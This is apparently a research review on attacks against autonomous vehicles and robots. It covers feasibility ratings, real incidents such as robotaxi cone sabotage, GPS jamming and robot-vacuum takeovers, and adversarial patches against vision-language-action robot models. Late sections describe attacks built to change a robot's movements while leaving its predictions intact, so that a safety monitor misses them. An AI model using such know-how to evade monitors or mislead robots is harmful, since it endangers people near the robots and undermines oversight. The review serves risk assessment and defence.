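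Changing what an attacker is assumed to know can also move a feasibility rating by two levels. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulated an attack on a car's internal network and found that an attacker without confidential design data could do about as much harm as one who had it. Removing the requirement for that data lowered the score by 13 points and raised feasibility from low to high.

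They also found that the rating does not reflect how easily an attack is detected. None of its five factors directly measures how hard it is to stay unnoticed. Their own attack set off alarms at most 2.4% of the time, while the cruder attacks they compared it with did so 66% to 100% of the time, yet four of the cruder attacks received the same maximum risk value.

### Two ratings for stickers

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) applied the points method to 35 published attacks on cameras, including the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The stickers received 11 points for needing full knowledge of the model, 8 for needing several experts, 1 for a working range of up to 10 metres and none for equipment. The total of 20 means low feasibility, and the overall risk value was 2 out of 5. Two projector attacks and a laser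 aimed at traffic lights received the maximum risk value, mainly because they could cause severe harm and required no knowledge of the model.

A total of 20 points is the lowest that still counts as low feasibility. With partial knowledge, which Kühr and colleagues score at 5 points, the stickers' total would be 14 and their feasibility medium. With no knowledge, the total would be 9 and the feasibility high. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether stickers designed on one model also fool another, and the tests on production cars don't show whether they generally do.

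Kühr and colleagues also changed the method in two ways that affect the comparison. They left out elapsed time because they thought it meant little for attacks on hardware characteristics. For stickers, elapsed time could add no points if the attacker prints a finished design, or 17 if the attacker spends several months developing one. They also measured the window of opportunity by the distance at which researchers had tested each attack. This favours a laser that works from far away over a sticker, although an attacker can put up a sticker at night and leave, while a laser operator has to be there when the car passes.

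Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rated a similar attack differently. In their example, a sticker on a vehicle makes a detector register an empty road. They rated the attack's feasibility medium because the attacker has to get physically close. They did not report points for the other factors, so readers cannot tell which assumption explains the difference between the two ratings. Breier and Hou cite a complaint from the car industry that the points method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

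### The University of California risk score

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to estimate how likely an attacker is to use each kind of attack in daily life. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023, sorted the physical attacks on vehicle perception into eight types, and scored each type as

Risk = D × S × C,

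where D stands for how easily the attacker can deploy the attack, S for how stealthy it is and C for how affordable it is. Each factor is 1, 2/3 or 1/3, and higher values favour the attacker.

| Attack type | D | S | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
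| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection, laser or infrared light, sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A printed image in this ranking is an ordinary picture of something like a pedestrian, which needs no computed pattern and can pass for a roadside advertisement. A patch scores lower only because its noisy pattern looks odd. Chakraborty and Chen estimate that the equipment for a laser attack costs around $10,000, and they describe it as hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. The laser attack therefore gets the lowest value for all three factors, for a score of 1/27, or about 0.04. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one by Kühr and colleagues, who put projectors and some lasers at the top and the stop-sign stickers near the bottom.

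Chakraborty and Chen say that they chose the values subjectively and that real ones would require a user study. Two earlier studies offer some evidence on stealth. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) showed people with driving experience a picture of a physical patch, and 80% said they would take over from the car. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), participants judged a traffic cone reshaped to fool both sensors to look at least as innocent as a normal one. Both results fit the table, which rates 3D objects as stealthier than patches. But people who examine a picture for a study are probably more alert than people on an ordinary drive, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

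*The Outline of Deception* describes a trade-off between how well a patch works and how well it blends in, so patch designers can't simply choose a less noticeable pattern. This is a problem for any score that treats its factors as independent. The same problem arises with the laser, because bulky equipment is both hard to deploy and easy to see, so the score penalises the laser twice for its bulk.

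Independence would not justify the formula anyway. Let A be the event that an attacker uses a particular attack. If the three factors are independent, both in general and among the attacks that people actually use, probability theory gives

P(A | D, S, C) = P(A | D) × P(A | S) × P(A | C) / P(A)².

Chakraborty and Chen leave out the division by P(A)². If P(A) is the same for all eight types, this doesn't change how the types rank. But the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 1 for printed images doesn't mean that an attacker is certain to use one.

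Multiplication also exaggerates the differences between attacks. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) instead rates an attack path by its hardest step. Similarly, rating each attack by the hardest of its three factors gives the patch 0.67 and the laser 0.33, which reduces the gap between them from 18-fold to twofold.

The score leaves out four factors that Chakraborty and Chen plan to add: the attacker's knowledge, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to changing conditions, and whether researchers tested it on a whole vehicle. Without the first factor, the patch gets full marks for deployment because it is easy to stick up, although Hamon and Junklewitz found that the hard part was making a patch that worked.

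A rough calculation shows how much effectiveness could matter. Hiding attacks worked in 6.67% of the combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars, and a laser hid a pedestrian 20 to 30 metres away in 96% of measurements at 60 km/h. Multiplying the scores by these rates gives

- 0.67 × 0.0667 ≈ 0.044 for the patch
- 0.037 × 0.96 ≈ 0.036 for the laser.

The gap between the printed attack and the laser nearly closes. This is only an illustration, because the two rates measure different things. The patch rate is the share of combinations that kept a sign off a car's display for a whole approach, while the laser rate is how often one detector missed a pedestrian. Using a different rate for the printed attack would also bring the gap back. Ma and colleagues' false signs appeared on the display on 97% of passes, and at that rate the printed attack again scores about 18 times as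 high as the laser.

Costs can change quickly too. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), the materials for a mirror attack on LiDAR cost tens of dollars, and Yahia and colleagues note that it requires no electronics or custom fabrication. If an analyst gave mirrors 2/3 for deployment, 2/3 for stealth and 1 for cost, the mirrors would score 0.44, twelve times the laser's score. But mirrors may not replace the laser for every goal, because nobody has used them to hide a pedestrian from a car at road speed.

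### Who escapes each burden

Feasibility ratings describe what an attack requires, but how hard those requirements are to meet depends on the attacker. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes insiders, who have valid credentials for a vehicle's networks, from outsiders, whose limited access restricts what they can try. An engineer who works on a car's sign detector already has the knowledge that accounts for 11 of the stickers' 20 points, and can test designs in private.

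An insider who can change the car's software has little need for a physical attack such as a sticker, though. NISCG (2026), a group in which EU countries cooperate on cybersecurity, ranks suppliers under government or military pressure among the top risks to connected and automated vehicles. Such a supplier could hide malicious functions in a product or change how the automated driving system works. It could deliver the change through a normal over-the-air update and so bypass many of the controls that type approval requires. The attacker would not have to go to a particular place or repeat the attack, since one update can reach many cars. For attacks with printed patches and lasers, the more relevant insider is probably one who leaks a model to somebody outside the company.

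States can also pay for preparation. Several experts and several pieces of made-to-order equipment add 17 points to a rating, but a government agency may already have both. A $10,000 laser would be a trivial expense for a state, but its operators would still have to stand near a road with visible equipment. A state with influence over a supplier might prefer to use that influence instead.

Ordinary owners can learn about the target more easily than the word "confidential" suggests. Breier and Hou note that owners have unlimited time with their own cars and can buy spare parts. An analyst without a car can buy the same computer on the parts market and study it in a laboratory, including anything identical in every unit, such as a shared key. Equipment for inducing faults in a chip starts at tens of dollars for one method and a few hundred for another. A workshop has less time with each car,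 but it has tools and a legitimate reason to open it.

Attackers who buy ready-made tools also skip most of the preparation. ud din and Ahmed mention documented car thefts in which the thieves used inexpensive devices to send false messages on the car's internal network. A thief can use such a device without being able to design one. Theft supports a market for these tools because each success gives the thief a car to sell. A similar trade in patches would need customers with some other motive, since causing a car to misread a sign gives the attacker nothing to sell.

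Knowledge and equipment therefore look like temporary barriers, at least for a model that stays in service for years. The need to be at the roadside is more lasting, because a laser operator would be just as visible if the price of the laser fell to $100. This need limits laser attacks more than patches, since the operator risks being seen with every car, while someone who puts up a patch takes that risk once and can then leave.

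### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

Direct evidence on AI assistance covers only the preparation of digital attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents broke about a fifth of the real research defences. To do this, they had to understand a paper, get unfamiliar code to run and adapt an attack to it, which is close to the work that occupied Hamon and Junklewitz. This suggests that AI assistance could reduce the expertise needed to rebuild a published patch. But the agents worked on stored images and had each defence's code, so the benchmark did not test whether an attack would still work once printed, or on a car whose system the attacker does not know.

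In a better test, people with no training in machine learning would try to reproduce a published result on a research model, half of them with an AI assistant. The test would compare the hours each group spent and how well their printed patches worked under fixed laboratory conditions. The results could change official ratings. If assisted laymen did as well as specialists, Kühr and colleagues' total for the stop-sign stickers would lose its 8 points for expertise and fall from 20 to 12. That would change the rating from low feasibility to high, even if the attacker still needed full knowledge of the model.

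## What attackers have done to vehicles and robots in use

Unlike feasibility ratings, which estimate what attackers could do, incident records show which attacks people have chosen, though they omit any that nobody noticed. By late 2026, people had stopped driverless taxis with traffic cones, disrupted part of a taxi service with bogus ride orders, interfered with satellite navigation over parts of Europe and taken control of household robots over the internet. None of these incidents involved a computed adversarial patch or a laser aimed at a LiDAR.

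Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the record of real attacks on vehicles and robots. Those who test against the most likely attacker see it as good evidence of how attackers choose their methods. Supporters of worst-case testing reply that few driverless machines were in use until recently, and that a subtle attack could be mistaken for a fault.

### Driverless taxis

In San Francisco in 2023, people immobilised driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, described a video in which the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed how. Mission Local (2023) reported that on 8 July four people met with bicycles and cones at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported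 dozens of incidents over a few months. It also said that a car stayed frozen until someone removed the cone, whereas KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* said that a technician had to come and reset it.

The activists wanted attention while officials were considering whether to let driverless services expand. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that an expensive self-driving car disabled by a common cone was a funny image that could captivate people. A subtle attack would have been useless to them because the public would not have noticed it.

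A man in Denver has used cones more aggressively, blocking Waymo cars with them and with his Toyota, then throwing eggs at the cars. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe he has egged the cars about 30 times since Waymo started service there in September 2026. The police have photographs and video of him, and they traced the Toyota to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers. Tangermann (2026) suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that he may resent the competition, but nobody has established his motive.

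By late November, prosecutors were still collecting evidence but did not think he had committed a crime, since the eggs had caused no damage. Waymo disagrees, because it had to take cars out of service and clean them. Stumpf puts the cleaning cost at up to $2,000, while Tangermann puts the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000.

The Denver cars seem to have detected the cones correctly. Tangermann explains that they treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, so a car with a more accurate detector would be just as easy to trap. Engineers would have to change how the car decides whether a cone marks a genuine closure, which could make it less safe around roadworks.

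The cars also worked normally when 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco in July 2025. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, called it a denial-of-service attack, the term for overwhelming a website with requests. Nobody took the rides, and according to SFist (2025), Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, or about $250 in all. Waymo suspended rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

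Other people damage the cars. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood. The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described an attack that left a passenger helpless inside the car. People have also set Waymos on fire and slashed their tyres. These attackers don't need to fool the car, but its design still affects the harm because a passenger with no controls can't drive away.

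### Interference with satellite navigation

Attacks on sensors happen outside the laboratory, and those on satellite navigation receivers happen on a large scale. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals from satellites. Jamming covers these signals with radio noise so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false position.

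The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing had affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures aren't comparable, because one event can affect many flights.

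On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes over the southern North Sea. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* uses flight data to place the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) blames a Russian ship. The foundation campaigns for better protection of satellite navigation, so it has an interest in the issue, but HEXBIRD's location is consistent with a ship.

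Later that month, GPS interference over northern Europe disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland. The crew climbed, approached a runway from another direction and still landed on time, according to Katola (2026) in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*. A Danish naval officer attributed the interference over Stockholm mostly to Russia, while an analyst traced it to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. Both accounts could be true, but neither proves who was responsible.

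This kind of interference requires a transmitter and someone who can operate it, but no knowledge of the victim's software. It also affects every receiver within range, including those the attacker isn't targeting. EconoTimes links the growth in interference to military competition, which suggests that many of the affected airliners were not the intended targets. An evaluator who asks only who would want to attack a particular delivery drone could therefore miss one of the more likely ways for it to lose track of its position.

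These figures are weak evidence of how a machine without a crew would handle interference. The Finnair pilots noticed the problem and had another way to land. EconoTimes lists shipping among the exposed industries, but the counts above cover aircraft and don't measure how often interference sends a ship or drone off course.

### Robots taken over through software flaws

The clearest malicious takeovers of robots in use involved vacuum cleaners. In 2024 an attacker took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities within a few days. The attacker drove the robots around and shouted obscenities through their speakers, according to *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), an ABC News report held in the AI Incident Database. One robot chased a dog around a Los Angeles home, and one in El Paso shouted racial slurs until its owners unplugged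 it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that the number of affected robots is unclear.

After a hacked robot vacuum shouted racial slurs, Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services (OECD, *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs*, 2025). ABC had earlier taken control of a nearby Ecovacs robot over Bluetooth, so the product had other weaknesses. Neither method involves the robot's vision or navigation models.

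Researchers have found ways to take over far more robots than criminals are known to have attacked:

| Machine | Disclosed | What the researcher could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | February 2026 | Reach the controls, cameras and microphones of about 7,000 robots | Two patches that month |
| Shark vacuums | 2026 | Use access to one vacuum to control a second | Fixed in July 2026 |
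| Unitree G1 humanoid | August 2026 | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Server fix in July; software update in September |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog | 2026 | Steer the robot and use its cameras from its own Wi-Fi network | No fix reported by early December |
| Eiliko toy | October 2026 | Change what a reporter's toy said, and apparently reach all 68,000 in use | The maker would not answer questions |

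The DJI case began as a hobby project. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated (Lichtenberg, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, 2026). The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) puts the number of vacuums exposed at 7,000. Azdoufal also found the problem with the Eiliko toys (TechSpot, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, 2026). The DJI case is a real example of AI helping someone break into a robot, though Azdoufal already knew how to program.

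In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an earlier Unitree flaw that let an attacker take over four of the company's walking robots by Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports their warning that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. Olivier Laflamme, who found the 2026 flaw, says it could spread the same way, but he tested it on only two robots in one room. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that Laflamme has not checked whether the September update works.

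Robots were already exposed online by 2018, when *Scanning the Internet for ROS* reported a search for unprotected robots running ROS, a widely used robot software. The researchers took over one of these robots with its owner's consent. They also found two of their own, a two-armed robot and a drone, which they had not meant to put online.

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 needed neither a login nor any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety.

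These counts cover flaws, not attacks, and they depend on where security researchers look. A printed patch that misleads a detector may never appear in a database of software flaws, because no faulty line of code causes the error. The database is therefore good evidence that many robots have ordinary weaknesses, but not that these outnumber the weaknesses in their learned models.

### Goals, access and skill

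Sorted by what each attacker wanted and needed, the incidents outside research have little in common with most published attacks on perception.

| Incident | Apparent goal | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on taxis, 2023 | Publicity for a protest | Standing next to the car | None |
| Bogus ride orders, 2025 | A prank | Customer accounts | None, but 50 willing people |
| Eggs and cones, 2026 | Unknown, perhaps a grudge | Next to the car | None |
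| Satellite interference | Probably military | A transmitter within range | Some training and special equipment |
| Ecovacs takeovers, 2024 | Harassment | The internet, by the company's account | Low if the attacker used stolen passwords |

No attacker in the table needed to know anything about a learned model. Under the points method of ISO/SAE 21434, harder attacks score higher. An attack with a traffic cone would score 0 or 1, because it takes minutes and requires no expertise, only public knowledge and ordinary equipment. Kühr and colleagues gave an attack with stop-sign stickers a score of 20.

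Most of these attackers wanted to cause disruption, get attention or upset someone, and none is known to have tried to make a vehicle crash. Much of the research on patches and lasers assumes an attacker who wants a collision or a dangerous manoeuvre. Such attackers may be rare, or they may use ordinary weapons, and in either case these incidents are poor evidence of which method they would choose.

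### What incident collections can show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for adversarial examples and found none. Their search is still useful evidence, but it is four years old and predates much of the growth in driverless taxis, so it can't establish that nobody had used a computed patch or spoofed a LiDAR by the end of 2026. That would take a new search of the full text of each entry, since a title or label can leave out what happened.

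The MITRE ATLAS catalogue uses the term "adversarial attack" for what appears to be the tax-office fraud that Raff and colleagues examined, which relied on stolen photographs and deepfakes. Counting every entry with that label as an attack with a computed pattern would overstate how often criminals use such patterns.

ATLAS also mixes crimes with tests by researchers. An early list of its case studies, preserved in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, has 11 titles. Only one mentions a physical adversarial attack, MITRE's own test on face identification, and none mentions a vehicle. ATLAS has since grown well beyond that list, and in May 2026 Cunningham (2026) announced more case studies and a filter for the maturity of each technique. The filter should make it easier to separate methods criminals have used from those only researchers have demonstrated.

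Counting entries in the AI Incident Database is also a poor way to measure how often attacks happen. The database groups the Ecovacs attacks in several cities under a single incident, and a database that relies on news reports will miss anything that journalists don't cover.

### How much a missing record proves

An empty record is strong evidence only if an attack would probably have appeared in it. Suppose A attacks have taken place, someone recognises each one as an attack with probability d, and a recognised attack becomes public with probability q. If the cases are independent and reports are rare, the chance that none becomes public is about

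e^(−A × d × q).

This falls below 5% once A × d × q reaches 3. An empty record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only totals above

3/(d × q).

The limit is about four attacks if people recognise 90% of attacks and 90% of those become public, but it rises to 60 if they recognise only 10% and half of those become public. Nobody knows these rates for patches or lasers, but the incidents give some idea of what affects the rates.

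Few machines are in use, which limits what can be learned from their record. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf, and add about 4 million a week. At that pace, they would cover the same distance in under 16 months. Even if no attack was recorded over those miles, the true rate of recorded attacks could be as high as one per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at the current pace.

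The argument is weaker for ordinary cars with sign-reading cameras, which have been common for years. The 2016 Teslas that McAfee tested were on the road long before Waymo's fleet grew large. But an attacker gains very little by making a dashboard show the wrong speed limit, and the driver may dismiss it as a glitch.

Owners can mistake an attack for a fault. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, at first took the Ecovacs attack for a glitch and rebooted the vacuum, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). People could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that the company blamed congestion, but to someone on the street,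 the scene might have looked much like the result of a mass ride order.

This explanation is more convincing for lasers than for patches. A patch stays on the sign until someone removes it, so an investigator may find it. An infrared laser leaves nothing at the scene, and the only evidence may be in the car's data. A lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that attackers have not used patches than that they have not used lasers.

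The public seems to have learned about the mass ride order in October 2025, about three months after it happened, when Walz posted about it. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that DJI told The Verge it had fixed its vacuum flaw, and that about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of robots still reporting live. These cases suggest that outsiders can't rely on companies, which have reasons to keep quiet, for a prompt and complete account. Pranksters and researchers often publicise what they have done, as they did here. Someone who wants to injure a passenger or extort money from an operator doesn't have the same reason to publicise it, so the public record probably overrepresents stunts.

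*Easier options.* Under this explanation, people really aren't using patches or lasers, because a cone or a stolen password serves them better. The other three explanations allow for attacks that nobody has recorded, or for too few machines to attack. The incidents directly support this one, but it holds only while the easy methods work. If Waymo taught its cars to recognise a malicious cone, a protester would probably try a blanket or a parked car before a computed pattern.

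Known incidents have involved cones, blocked roads, lost satellite signals and stolen accounts, which is a strong reason to test against all of these. If few people would recognise an attack, its absence from the known incidents is a much weaker reason to leave it out of testing, especially if it could cause a serious crash.

### Records that would settle the question

Satellite interference is unusually well documented because aircraft broadcast data about their navigation that outsiders can collect. HEXBIRD could therefore reconstruct the November event without help from the airlines. Driverless cars provide no comparable public data, so outsiders can't tell whether their sensors suffer less interference or whether it goes unnoticed.

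Summarizing even good data too coarsely can hide an attack. The daily map from GPSJAM, a site that tracks interference, showed nothing unusual for the North Sea on 9 November. This is probably because the interference lasted only 19 minutes, about 1% of a day, and so affected a small share of that day's flights. Annual totals of unexplained stops by driverless cars could similarly hide a short series of attacks at one junction.

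A reporting requirement limited to crashes would also miss most of the incidents described here. Cones and bogus orders stop cars without a collision, as would a phantom obstacle. A more useful requirement would cover unexplained emergency stops, missed traffic signs and sudden disagreements between sensors. Operators would report how many of these events they had examined and how many showed signs of tampering, even if none did.

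Investigators would need several kinds of data from the seconds before each event:

- Camera images of any sign the car missed or misread, together with earlier images of the same sign from other cars in the fleet. A new sticker would show up in the comparison.
- The LiDAR's points before any filtering, which would show the scatter from a flooding attack.
- The position from satellites alongside the position from the car's other sensors.
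- Logins and remote commands, which would distinguish a stolen account from a fault in the driving software.

An independent body could then check a random sample of unexplained events. If it examined 3,000 and found no tampering, very probably fewer than 0.1% of all such events involved tampering, provided the data would reveal it. To test whether the data would, investigators could stage a few patch and laser attacks on a closed track and mix the recordings into the sample without telling the reviewers.

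## Robots and agents controlled by language models

Attackers have taken over household robots without having to fool a learned model. Vision-language-action models could make fooling the model more attractive, because a single model links camera images to the robot's movements, and companies often build it on a model that anyone can download. In simulation, a single adversarial patch can make such a robot fail almost every task. It is disputed whether these models also make attacks easier in practice, since there is little evidence from real robots and the attacker usually has to get something into the robot's view.

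### From image and instruction to movement

Most of the studies below use OpenVLA, a published model for robot arms. It receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as to put a cup on a plate. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each describing a small area of it. Gao and colleagues explain that OpenVLA combines two published encoders for this step: SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Another component converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the instruction as one sequence and outputs a movement.

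The movement consists of seven numbers. Three change the gripper's position, three change its rotation, and one opens or closes it. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats:

aₜ = f(xₜ, l) and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).

Here xₜ is the image at time t, l is the instruction, aₜ is the movement, and sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. OpenVLA divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 steps, so an error of one step changes that value by only about 0.4% of its range. An attack therefore has to cause a large error or repeat a small one. A patch that stays in view can repeat an error because it can affect every image.

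Engineers have fewer places to check for errors in a single language model that controls a robot arm than in a modular self-driving car, where separate stages pass labels to one another. They can still limit the arm's speed and force, or stop it when someone comes near.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that systems built on the same vision encoder all inherit its weaknesses. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an adversarial patch without access to the target's own model.

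### Patches in view of a robot arm

Researchers usually test these attacks on LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows written instructions to handle objects. It has four sets of ten tasks, and a trial succeeds only if the robot completes the whole task. The tests are closed-loop, but many researchers paste the patch into the camera images instead of placing it in the simulated scene.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the earliest patch studies, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, in which the attacker had full knowledge of OpenVLA. In simulation, their strongest attack made the robot fail every task, compared with 23.5% of tasks without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. In 100 trials on a real arm, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points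 either way. It is unclear how many of those trials would have failed without the patch.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gave the attacker less time to watch the robot. The attacker saw only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task lasting up to 520 steps, then had to use one fixed patch for the rest. When the attacker saw 40 frames, the simulated robot failed 72% to 90% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. When the attacker saw 10, it failed 33% to 83%.

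The study calls this attacker grey-box, but the method still uses the model's gradients and internal attention maps, so the restriction is mainly on what the attacker sees of the robot. The failure rates also include failures the attack did not cause. In the 2024 tests, OpenVLA failed 46% of the longest tasks without a patch.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, came closer to physical conditions. They placed the patch in the simulated scene as a flat square 25 centimetres wide, under the object the robot had to pick up, so it appeared in the right perspective and objects could cover part of it. They made the patch with full knowledge of one model, FastWAM, and tested it on four others without using their internals. The table shows the share of 400 trials in which each model completed its task, for one of the study's two versions of the patch.

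| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The random patch is a valuable control that many patch studies lack. It alone caused more than half of FastWAM's decline, so that model has trouble with any unfamiliar square under the object. Most of the decline in the other four models came from the computed pattern.

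The patch's position mattered almost as much as its pattern. When it lay elsewhere on the table, every model except π0 completed 75% to 91% of its tasks. The attacker therefore needs to reach the spot where the robot will pick something up, and someone who can do that can also take the object away.

Unlike removing the object, the patch gives an attacker some control over when the robot fails. In tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second. Across the five models, the robot completed only 3% of the tasks, but in 87% of the failed trials it had handled the first object correctly. This could appeal to an attacker who wants a robot to go wrong halfway through a job, but someone who only wants the job to fail has easier options. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot, but their main paper gives no success rate for those tests.

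Other researchers assume an attacker who can run the target model but not look inside it. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) wants the robot to make a particular wrong movement whenever the patch is visible, and in one version sees only the movements the model outputs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) assumes similar access and puts the pattern on a ball in the robot's workspace. A robot model returns several numbers for each image, which gives the attacker far more information than the sign on a car's dashboard. But the attacker must be able to submit images to the model, which isn't possible just by watching someone else's robot from across a room.

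### Models that predict the scene

FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which learn to control a robot and to predict how the scene will change. Some predict the scene before they act, but FastWAM uses prediction only in training.

Designers also hope to use predictions as a safety check, with a monitor that blocks movements whose predicted results look dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look safe.

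*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether an attacker can change a robot's movements without much affecting its predictions. The attacker intercepts the camera feed, can alter every pixel slightly, and sees only the model's outputs. The tests were digital and took place in simulation. The table shows the share of LIBERO tasks completed by three versions of a world-action model.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Attack on movements | Attack that also preserves the prediction |
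|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs movements only | 96.5% | Not reported | 43.1% | Not applicable |
| Predicts scene and movement together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts scene first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The two models that predict scenes did better under attack than the one that outputs only movements. That order did not hold on a second benchmark, RoboTwin, where the model that predicts the scene before it moves lost 17.5 percentage points and the other two lost between 7 and 8. These results are not good evidence that predicting scenes makes a robot either safer or easier to attack.

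Random noise caused most of the damage to the two predicting models, and the deliberate attack added only nine or ten points. The evidence that an attack could escape a monitor is also limited, because trying to preserve the prediction reduced the change in the predicted scene by only about 7%. A test with a working monitor would show whether the remaining change is small enough to go unnoticed.

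This threat model requires access to the robot's camera data, and Li, Yang and Wang don't claim that anyone could produce the same changes in the physical surroundings. Their unoptimised program also took about 3 to 31 seconds to prepare the altered image for each decision, depending on the model and the number of queries. Delays that long would make a real robot visibly stall, although a simulator can wait.

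### Published weights and further training

A company that downloads OpenVLA usually trains it further on data from its own robots. An attacker can download the original weights but not the further-trained ones, so the attacker has full knowledge of the company's model only if the company left the weights unchanged.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a weakness survives further training in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. They made adversarial patches using published versions of OpenVLA, then pasted them into the simulated camera images of other models without using those models' internals. Most of the targets were OpenVLA-OFT models, which are OpenVLA models trained further with an improved method. The last target, π0, has a different design and training data. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

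| Target | No patch | Patch made on a version trained in the same simulator | Patch made on the base model with real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA-OFT model for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| Four OpenVLA-OFT models, one per set of tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

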